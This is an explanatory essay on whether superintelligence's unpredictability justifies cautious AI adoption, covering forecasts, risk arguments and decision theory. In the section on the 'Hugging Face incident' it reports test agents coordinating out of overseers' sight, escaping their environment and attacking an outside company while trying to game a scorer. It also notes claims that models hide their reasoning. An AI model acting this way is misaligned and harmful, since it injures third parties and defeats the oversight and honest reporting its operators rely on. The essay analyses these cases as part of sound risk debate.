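# Should people adopt AI cautiously because superintelligence is unpredictable? The arguments for and against precaution

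## What does the claim say?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not exist yet. Many leading AI companies say they want to build it, but nobody, including those companies, can confidently predict what it would do. Some people conclude that individuals, firms and governments should be slow to rely on the AI they already have. Opponents reply that this does not follow, or that people should instead adopt AI sooner, because societies learn what a technology does by using it and because delay also harms people.

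Much of the disagreement comes from confusing claims about using current AI with claims about building more powerful systems. Someone can want companies to stop building ever more powerful systems and still use a chatbot every day, or distrust chatbots and have no opinion on superintelligence.

### Five premises and a conclusion

People who hold the view rarely state it whole. Put in order, it runs like this:

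1. Developers may build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Nobody can predict what it will do well enough to rule out catastrophe.
3. When a possible harm is unpredictable and irreversible, restraint is the right course, so long as it comes at a reasonable cost.
4. Widespread use of AI now makes a bad outcome likelier, or harder to escape.
5. Restraint in use costs less than the things it protects are worth.

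Therefore people, firms and governments should adopt AI cautiously: in stages, within limits, and in ways they can still reverse, until they know more.

Even someone who gives superintelligence a one in twenty chance of arriving this century can accept premise 1, though without the word "soon", which removes some of the urgency. Definitions also differ. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public appeal, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Mary-Anne Williams, in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, sets the bar at the collective intelligence of humanity. That is presumably much harder to reach, so a forecast based on one definition doesn't apply to the other. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the idea outright, calling superintelligence "incoherent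 as usually conceptualized".

"Catastrophe" in premise 2 means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Other serious harms, such as mass unemployment, don't count. Defenders of the premise need to show only that nobody can rule out catastrophe, not that it is likely. That makes premise 2 easier to defend, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend, because premise 3 has to establish that being unable to rule out catastrophe is a reason to act. Premise 3 is related to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a serious harm.

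Premise 4 connects the first three premises, which concern a machine that does not exist, to the conclusion, which concerns software that people have on their phones. Without such a connection, the argument would show at most that developers should hold back. Premise 4 offers two connections, and the argument needs only one of them to hold. Using AI today might make catastrophe more likely, for instance if customers' money pays for the next, more powerful system. Or it might not change the likelihood but make the outcome harder to escape, because people who have handed over their work and their decisions cannot easily take them back.

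Premises 2 and 5 are in tension. If nobody can estimate how likely catastrophe is, nobody can calculate the value of restraint, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that restraint protects more than it gives up. Defenders can offer a rough probability after all, or argue that the stakes are so large that nearly any probability would justify restraint. They can also recommend trials and limits rather than outright refusal, so that restraint sacrifices too little for the comparison to matter much.

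The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. A precaution with small downsides can still be worth taking at those odds. But an opponent can challenge the argument by disputing any one premise, and two people can both reject the conclusion even if they disagree about nearly all the premises.

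### The basic terms

Adoption covers both whether a person, firm or public body decides to use AI and how much they then rely on it. Development is building and training new systems, and deployment is a developer releasing a system for others to use. OpenAI developed the models behind ChatGPT by training them, then deployed them by putting ChatGPT on the internet. A teacher who starts planning her lessons with ChatGPT has adopted it to a small degree, and to a much greater degree if she can no longer plan them without it.

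An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks itself, using tools. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are a current example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It flags changes in a user's email and calendar, browses websites on its own remote computer, and can sign in to accounts if the user allows it. It can also pay for things, though the user confirms every payment.

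The last distinction is between risk and deep uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities fairly well. A life insurer, for example, cannot tell which customers will die next year but can predict fairly well how many will. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the outcomes or their probabilities, or cannot estimate them well. People still put numbers on AI catastrophe. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, reports in Arab News that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned of a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Williams cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent for human extinction in the coming decades. Unlike an insurer's figures, these estimates are not based on records of past cases, but they usefully show how worried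 two well-informed people are.

### Caution in use and caution in building

Imagine a clinic considering an AI note-taker that listens to consultations and drafts the record, which the doctor reads, corrects and signs. A year later, the supplier offers an agent that reads the same notes, orders blood tests and books the follow-up visit.

A careful clinic would start with two doctors, keep its old way of taking notes available, and compare drafts with recordings. It would move even more slowly with the agent, because a bad order ends with a needle in a patient's arm, while a bad draft sits on a screen until somebody reads it. The clinic might therefore hold every order until a doctor approves it. This is caution in using AI, and it doesn't affect how fast any laboratory trains its next model.

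A law that forbade training any system more powerful than today's would be caution in building. It would barely affect the clinic, whose note-taker would keep working. The doctors could legally hand everything over to the agent the next day.

So a person can accept either demand and reject the other. Someone who fears superintelligence may think a note-taker is harmless and want doctors to have it at once. A hospital safety officer may not care what the laboratories are building but still want years of trials, and there are good grounds for wanting them. The American health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in internal validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that one cause was that the model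 had learned from whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help anyone detect sepsis before treatment starts.

The safety officer's reason and the superintelligence reason recommend much the same behaviour at first, which is why people confuse them, but their recommendations later diverge. Suppose the note-taker works almost perfectly for three years. The safety officer rightly relaxes, because she was worried about the error rate. Somebody who accepts the five premises has no such reason to relax. By then the doctors have lost the habit of writing notes and the clinic has let its typists go, and premise 4 is about that reliance. The most distinctive part of the claim, and the part a sceptic will find strangest, is that a tool that works well can be more of a problem than one that works badly, because nobody comes to depend on a tool that keeps failing.

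### Who is supposed to be cautious?

"People, firms and governments" covers four kinds of decision-maker, because governments both use AI and make rules for others. The premises are not equally relevant to all four.

A person who gives up ChatGPT reduces its weekly users by less than a billionth. Unless many others quit too, this barely changes whatever effect today's use has on the odds of catastrophe. But people do control how much they themselves depend on AI. A translator who lets AI write every first draft may find years later that she works badly without it.

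An organisation decides on behalf of staff and customers who may have had no say. It can also adopt AI without deciding to. Mediasat reports that OpenAI has switched dots on by default in ChatGPT's enterprise workspaces, so employees have agents available even if their company has never discussed it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of alumni of its small-business programme, about 74 percent of the owners who use AI had no formal policy on how their employees may use it (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

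Citizens who dislike how a government uses AI in a benefits office or a police force cannot switch to another provider, as a firm's customers can. The case for going slowly is probably strongest here, even without considering superintelligence. One person's choice to hold back has little effect, but a government can also use regulation to make everyone hold back at once. Everyone then bears the harms of delay, including patients who would gladly have accepted the risk.

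### How much people already use AI

AI is already very widely used. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that more than 100 million people pay for it. In the Census Bureau's survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent of American businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to the chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share in health care and social assistance was 27.6 percent. Earlier Census figures are lower partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now covers "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Agents are spreading fastest in big companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der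 Veken and colleagues (2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

Premise 4 depends heavily on reliance, though, and organisations can use AI without relying on it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but the executives themselves use it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of the small businesses used AI and 15 percent had fully built it into their core operations. These figures suggest that most organisations could still stop using AI without much difficulty, but it is much less clear whether that will be true in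 three years.

### From pausing training to pausing use

People first called for restraint in building AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since drawn 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They argued that companies were racing to build digital minds that nobody, not even their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

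The letter contains premises 1 to 3 in some form, but not premise 4. The signatories asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda or take over fulfilling jobs, which are questions about use. But their demand did not restrict users, and they ended by looking forward to a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems that already existed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed them.

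The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute also released, in October 2025, is if anything even less of a call to limit the use of AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute counts more than 134,000 signatories. The accompanying text says AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

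Other writers then applied the same caution to the use of AI. Williams, who teaches innovation at UNSW Business School in Sydney, started from the Statement and asked business leaders for "strategic prudence". She said boards should define where human judgment has authority over AI decisions, and risk teams should test whether a system's objectives could work against human welfare. She added that none of AI's benefits so far had required a superintelligence. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose backers object to replacing people with AI in ever more roles. That August, David Kyler's *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* applied the precautionary principle to surveillance, weapons without direct human control and other critical decisions. In the autumn, Mekelberg denied wanting to stop AI and asked societies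 to "develop and deploy" it at a pace that leaves time for discussion.

The reasons changed along with the target. Kyler worries mainly about privacy and weapons, and Mekelberg about entry-level jobs and machines that bypass human judgment. Both mention the possibility of a far larger disaster, but neither they nor Williams explain how a police camera or an office chatbot today would make a superintelligence more dangerous later. Premise 4 would justify moving from one demand to the other, but none of the three argues for it.

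### The main positions

Full supporters of cautious adoption accept all five premises. Supporters of a ban on development accept the first three and apply them to the companies that train models. People who regard AI as a normal technology want strict checks on high-stakes uses because of failures like the sepsis tool, and see no need to appeal to superintelligence. Innovation-first advocates would allow new technology by default and correct harms as they appear. Some people favour wide use for safety reasons, because they expect increasingly widespread use to reveal harms that research and patience would miss. Others reject premise 5 and hold that delay would lose more lives and income than restraint could protect. Still others, like Mekelberg, would slow development and use together rather than halt or race ahead.

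## How unpredictable is superintelligence?

Premise 2 is that nobody can predict what superintelligence will do well enough to rule out catastrophe. "Unpredictable" covers four unknowns: when superintelligence will arrive, what it will be able to do, what goals it will have, and how people and states will respond. People can forecast some of these much better than others. Several of the writers who insist most strongly on unpredictability are also confident about the eventual outcome, and the two positions are consistent.

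### When it will arrive

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of AI experts, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the crowd's date in July 2026 was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a less demanding "weakly general" one. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology and risk, guessed in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers, expects it in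 roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*.

Differing definitions explain part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and their median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But even people who use similar definitions disagree by a decade or more, so a plan that makes sense only if superintelligence arrives in 2029, or only if it arrives in 2050, is a bad plan.

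The pace of AI progress is easier to forecast than the date superintelligence will arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It was 150 in August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), which is close to the trend.

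Scores on individual tests, by contrast, can rise very quickly. In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and cut the set to 43 in June 2026. Some right answers may have been marked wrong in 2025 because of faulty problems, but this probably explains only a small part of the rise.

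A simple model of test scores shows how steady progress can produce such a leap. Let C be an AI model's general ability, D the difficulty of a test, and a the sharpness with which the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected share of right answers is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose that a is 0.4 and that the best model's ability rises by 15 points a year. When that model is 22.5 points below the test's difficulty, it gets about 0.01 percent of the answers right. A year later, the best model is 7.5 points below and gets about 5 percent. A year after that, it is 7.5 points above and gets about 95 percent. Ability rose by the same amount each year, but somebody who watched only this test would have seen little progress in the first year and a sudden jump in the second.

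The index is smooth because it averages many tests that models master at different times. This averaging also makes it hard to predict from the index which ability will come next. Nobody knows how difficult a task is for AI until some model begins to manage it, and there may be no good test for many of the abilities people worry about, such as misleading an auditor over several months. The trend can also change. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would now be far too low.

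### What it could do

The index measures performance on tasks that people set and can mark. Forecasts that go beyond such tasks face an older objection. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that our existing models of the future would stop working once minds greater than ours arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, explained the reason with chess. Anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger player could play just as well by making the moves they predicted.

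In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could do so could also make the same decisions, and so would be as capable as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more capable than any person. The proof applies even to someone who knows exactly what the system is trying to achieve.

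Yampolskiy's proof shows only that people cannot predict every decision a superintelligence makes. They might still predict most of them, or the few that matter. For example, a novice can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The proof also doesn't cover predictions made with help from machines. Someone with an exact copy of a system could in principle run the copy to see what it does, although running it might itself be dangerous.

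Still, the argument is hard to answer where it applies. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh compares our position to that of a pet dog trying to understand nuclear war, and calls this the hardest doomsday scenario to argue against. He reassures readers that such AI still seems some way off, but when it arrives doesn't affect the argument.

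Expertise helps less than one might hope in predicting what is possible. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well, but his knowledge of explosives gave him no reason to expect that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Nielsen suspects that the physical world contains more such possibilities and that superintelligence would find them sooner than we would. Nobody can check this in advance, and whether superior ability would give an AI real power over the world is a separate dispute.

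Chess also shows what a weaker player can predict. Players have ratings, and the standard Elo formula turns a gap in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point. A novice rated 1000 who plays a grandmaster rated 2500 should expect

1 / (1 + 10^(1500/400)) ≈ 0.0002

points per game, or about one point in every 5,600 games. The formula isn't reliable for gaps that wide, but nobody would bet on the novice. The novice can't say where the grandmaster's knight will go on move 20, and still knows who will win.

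So people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But the novice has to know what the grandmaster wants to predict who will win. If the grandmaster is playing his six-year-old daughter and wants her to win so that she enjoys the game, his greater skill makes her win more certain. Similarly, people need to know something about a superintelligence's aims to forecast the outcome.

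### What it would aim at

In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI staff argue that we know enough about superintelligence to expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods and understanding. Their argument has four steps: AI will not stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. None of these steps requires predicting what methods a superintelligence would use.

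The last step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually do better, whatever its final goal, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Irving accepts this and thinks it is little more than a description of planning. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that being able to plan means being able to find intermediate goals that help with long-term ones, and that companies are already working hard to train their models to do this well.

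Ignorance of the details can even make a bad outcome more certain. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, so anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose. In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Lauro Langosco distinguishes activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. Modern airliners rarely crash, and when one does, several things have usually gone wrong together, but a new computer program usually fails the first time someone runs it. If building superintelligence is more like writing a new program, not knowing what will go wrong is no reason to expect success. If it is more like modern aviation, MIRI's conclusion doesn't follow. However, airliners became safe only after decades of engineering, and nobody has that much experience with superintelligence.

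The weakest steps in MIRI's argument are the two about goals, because they are predictions about the inner workings of a machine that nobody has built. The best evidence comes from current models, and informed people interpret it differently. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model to behave well and then made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected a "phase shift" somewhere past human level, after which none of the existing data would apply.

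Irving gives an example from his time at the AI company DeepMind. Around 2022 his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did fairly well. They then taught it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would write horribly racist poems. More capable models probably carry good behaviour into new settings better than Sparrow did. Irving partly accepts this but doesn't want to count on it. The Sparrow example shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over, but it is little evidence of how often that will happen in much better models.

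Some critics object to any talk of an AI's goals. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and dismiss the question as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* criticizes them for this, arguing that whether an AI really wants anything affects what people should expect from it. It doesn't affect what to expect from Stockfish in a chess game, because the program beats nearly everyone either way. But the dispute is about whether an AI would develop aims outside the tasks it is given, and the analogy doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares there, because Stockfish has only ever played chess to win.

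A theory that justified near-certainty about the outcome should also produce distinctive predictions about what happens before it, and pessimists have made too few of them. Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions, yet according to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he thinks safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to maybe 2 percent. The two views are consistent, but his estimate needs an argument about a superintelligence's aims, which his proof of unpredictability doesn't supply.

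### How people and states will respond

Of the four unknowns, human reactions are probably no easier to forecast than the date. In 2023 the laboratories ignored the call for a six-month pause. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI chose on its own to withhold its newest model for safety reasons, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Few people who had watched the laboratories ignore the call for a pause would have predicted OpenAI's decision.

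Superintelligence is hard to predict partly because so few people are involved. Irving said one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow AI development. One change of mind in a group that small can alter the result, whereas the quirks of a billion people making small decisions tend to cancel out.

Predictions about superintelligence can also affect what happens. Nielsen points out that any sufficiently strong argument that superintelligence will kill people would probably lead them to try to prevent this. If they succeeded, the warning would look false even though it had helped prevent the deaths.

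Governments complicate prediction further, because each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a bill that AI safety advocates applauded, the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, according to TheWrap. People who believe this have a reason to keep developing AI, and doing so helps make the belief true. Yascha Mounk, who has interviewed Soares, says in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that he found Soares too pessimistic about the technology but very optimistic about public policy. Anyone who expects catastrophe without new rules but believes governments can agree on them is making two forecasts, and the one about governments may be less reliable.

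### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could solve cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. It meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had approved. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models online. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published these findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). According to Singal, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch.

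METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (Mother Jones, 2026) similarly reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on the problems and attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how to get the scorer to accept the results.

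OpenAI knew roughly what its agents were aiming at, since it had trained them to score well, but it didn't foresee their method, which harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The comparison with chess fails here because a grandmaster's surprising move can't hurt anyone who isn't playing, so a spectator can safely ignore the moves and just predict the winner. Outside chess, people need to know the method as well as the outcome.

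*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial carried by The Korea Times, argues instead that recent incidents of this kind had more to do with flaws in engineering and oversight than with mysterious new abilities. Known security practices, such as properly sealing off test environments and continuously monitoring agents, would reduce the danger. This is convincing as far as prevention goes. Engineers have long known that isolation fails when it is set up badly, and anyone reading the 70,000 messages as they arrived would have learned of the attack without an outside company's report.

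But a badly sealed test environment explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them then cooperated in an attack. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a key training technique behind ChatGPT, takes a much darker view than the editorial. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he believes that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and didn't set out to take full control. Those are very large differences, although Christiano could fairly reply that nobody at OpenAI had designed the agents to differ in these ways.

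*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) treats the incident as part of a series. It says that OpenAI's agents had been breaking loose since May and mentions a similar case at Anthropic. The repetition makes it less likely that the incident was a freak accident, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Bloomberg's editors, because companies with the same poor security habits would also have repeated failures.

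### Will anyone know in time?

Irving's essay in TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), is about what to do if these disputes stay open. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the number is precise. According to *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, on the news site Glavred, he used to answer "10 to 90 percent" because he felt he couldn't narrow it down, but later decided that the honest answer was the middle. He doesn't expect his estimate to go below 10 or above 90 percent before humanity has either survived or not.

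He argues that survival depends on what AI can do, what it is motivated to do, and what humans do, and that researchers disagree about the first two because all their evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. He expects the evidence that would settle the matter to exist only once superintelligence does, when it may be too late to change course. He concludes that people must act while they are still uncertain, and he wants them to pause development now. He is therefore arguing for caution in building AI, not in using it.

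The step about evidence is the most open to challenge. Irving himself now works at Resolution, a research organisation that tries to learn about superintelligence in advance, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce problems that will matter later. If that work can succeed, some of the disputes might narrow in time. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, raises a different objection in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by Liron Shapira. He argues that things will go badly wrong without killing everyone, and that people will then have the chance to stop. Shapira answers that he can't see who would be in a position to press the stop button. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Korman, because people survived the failure and studied it, and some to Shapira, because the company responsible was not the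 one that noticed it.

Researchers could find clear evidence in time that an AI is dangerous, but probably not that it is safe. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, thinks researchers may be able to show that a model has bad aims. He adds that failing to find any "tells us little", as Henry reports in *Whatever the Odds* (2026). This supports Irving's view that the disputes will stay open, at least if AI turns out to be safe.

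Current estimates of the risk AI poses to humanity vary widely. Henry describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics said that the survey's framing encouraged alarm. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two other exercises. Nine expert forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent, while 89 superforecasters and other experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain an eighty-fold gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that forecasters are "clueless". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but said in the same interview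 that 10 percent within a decade seemed not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), says that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

Some critics see this disarray as a reason to leave superintelligence out of policy altogether. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) contrasts it with 1945, when physicists asked whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire and could calculate the answer because they understood the laws involved. Witt (2025), in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, similarly notes that physicists agreed a bomb was possible within months of the discovery of fission, whereas a decade of debate about AI has produced no such agreement. An essay in Persuasion attacks the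 concept of superintelligence itself, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes no sense to speak of machines exceeding ours. It also calls runaway self-improvement a fallacy, because real processes nearly always level off.

The point about levelling off is true, but it doesn't show where AI would level off, which could be far above us. MIRI notes that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. The warnings also don't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Irving lists four skills that he thinks would be enough to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts from humans, and coordination among agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026). We can ask how good an AI is at each of these without defining intelligence. The two sides disagree about the facts on concealment. The Persuasion essay says readers can inspect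 a chatbot's deliberations just by clicking on them, while Irving says the newest models increasingly hide what they are thinking.

Critics reasonably ask for a detailed account of the danger, but Nielsen explains why they may never get one. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, then finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description can't show what superintelligence adds. He is right, but the point is awkward for his side because nobody can disprove a danger that nobody can describe. The critics' objection therefore has some force against laws that depend on the word "superintelligence". A regulator who must forbid it has to decide which systems count, and experts can't agree on that. The objection has much less force against a rule that companies must watch their agents during tests, since a regulator can write and enforce that rule without using the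 concept.

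## Does not knowing the outcome favour caution?

Premise 3 recommends restraint when a possible harm is unpredictable and irreversible. An obvious objection is that the benefits are unpredictable too. If nobody can foresee what superintelligence will do, it might cure most diseases as easily as it might kill everyone, so not knowing the outcome is no more reason to slow down than to hurry.

The usual reply is that adopting AI too fast is a worse mistake than adopting it too slowly. People may permanently lose everything if they move too fast, whereas moving too slowly only delays the benefits.

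This reply assumes three things. The first is that slow adoption lowers the chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't, people give up the early benefits without making the future any safer. The second is that the benefits will be worth as much later, which isn't true of all of them. A cure that arrives in 2045 instead of 2035 doesn't help a patient who dies in 2040. The third is that the delay is temporary. A society that permanently rejected a technology that could have ended most disease would also lose a better future, although its people would still be able to reverse the decision.

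Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also argue mathematically that greater uncertainty makes ruin, a loss from which a system cannot recover, more likely even if the average outcome stays the same. Suppose that the average result of a new technology is +10 on some scale, that anything below −50 is ruin, and that results follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 20, ruin lies three standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about 0.13 percent. If the standard deviation is 40, the probability is 6.7 percent, about fifty times higher. Very good results also become more likely, but they can't help a society that has already been ruined. So people who dismiss forecasts of doom because the models behind them are poor should arguably worry more, since poor models mean a wider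 spread of possible outcomes.

The argument that ignorance favours caution assumes that adopting AI widens the spread of outcomes more than holding back does, and that AI doesn't raise the average. In the example, if AI raised the average to 70, the probability of ruin would fall back to 0.13 percent even with the wider spread. People who expect enormous benefits from AI, including protection against other disasters, believe roughly that it will raise the average enough to offset the wider spread.

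### Working out the expected value

A small table with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

| | AI turns out well | Results are mixed | AI turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 100 | 40 | −1,000 |
| Slow adoption | 80 | 30 | 0 |

Slow adopters do a little worse in the good and mixed cases because they wait longer for the benefits. In the dangerous case, fast adoption ends in catastrophe, while slow adopters notice the danger, stop, and gain nothing.

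The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two cases. Then

fast adoption = 70(1 − p) − 1,000p

slow adoption = 55(1 − p)

Fast and slow adoption have equal expected value when p is about 1.5 percent. If p is 0.5 percent, fast adoption has the higher expected value, at 64.7 compared with 54.7. If p is 5 percent, slow adoption does, at 52.3 compared with 16.5. Current forecasts of an AI catastrophe fall on both sides of 1.5 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would favour fast adoption, and the 30.5 percent from the smaller group of forecasters would favour slow. Neither group was asked about adoption, but the gap between their forecasts shows that calculating expected value settles little when people disagree this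 much about the probability.

The zero in the slow row, which means that slow adopters always escape the catastrophe, matters even more than p. If slow adoption instead prevents the catastrophe in only one dangerous case out of ten, fast adoption is better unless p exceeds 13 percent. If it helps in only one case out of a hundred, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Someone who believes that a few laboratories will decide the outcome, whether or not clinics use AI note-takers, should therefore favour fast adoption even if they are quite worried about superintelligence.

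### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is attractive under deep uncertainty because it requires no probabilities. In the table, the worst result of fast adoption is −1,000 and the worst result of slow adoption is 0, so maximin favours slow adoption whether the chance of the −1,000 result is one in two or one in a billion.

But ignoring probabilities can lead to silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even for someone who is 99 percent sure that the second would yield 15.

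Maximin also fails to decide if slow adoption could lead to an equally bad catastrophe. A country that holds back might lose a war to one that didn't, or suffer an engineered pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If the worst outcome of slow adoption scores −1,000 instead of 0, the two worst outcomes are equal. The natural tie-breaker is to compare the next-worst outcomes, where fast adoption wins by 40 to 30. If the catastrophe of slow adoption scores −999, maximin favours slow adoption, and if it scores −1,001, maximin favours fast adoption. A one-point difference on an invented scale would therefore settle the choice even if one catastrophe were a hundred times more likely than the other.

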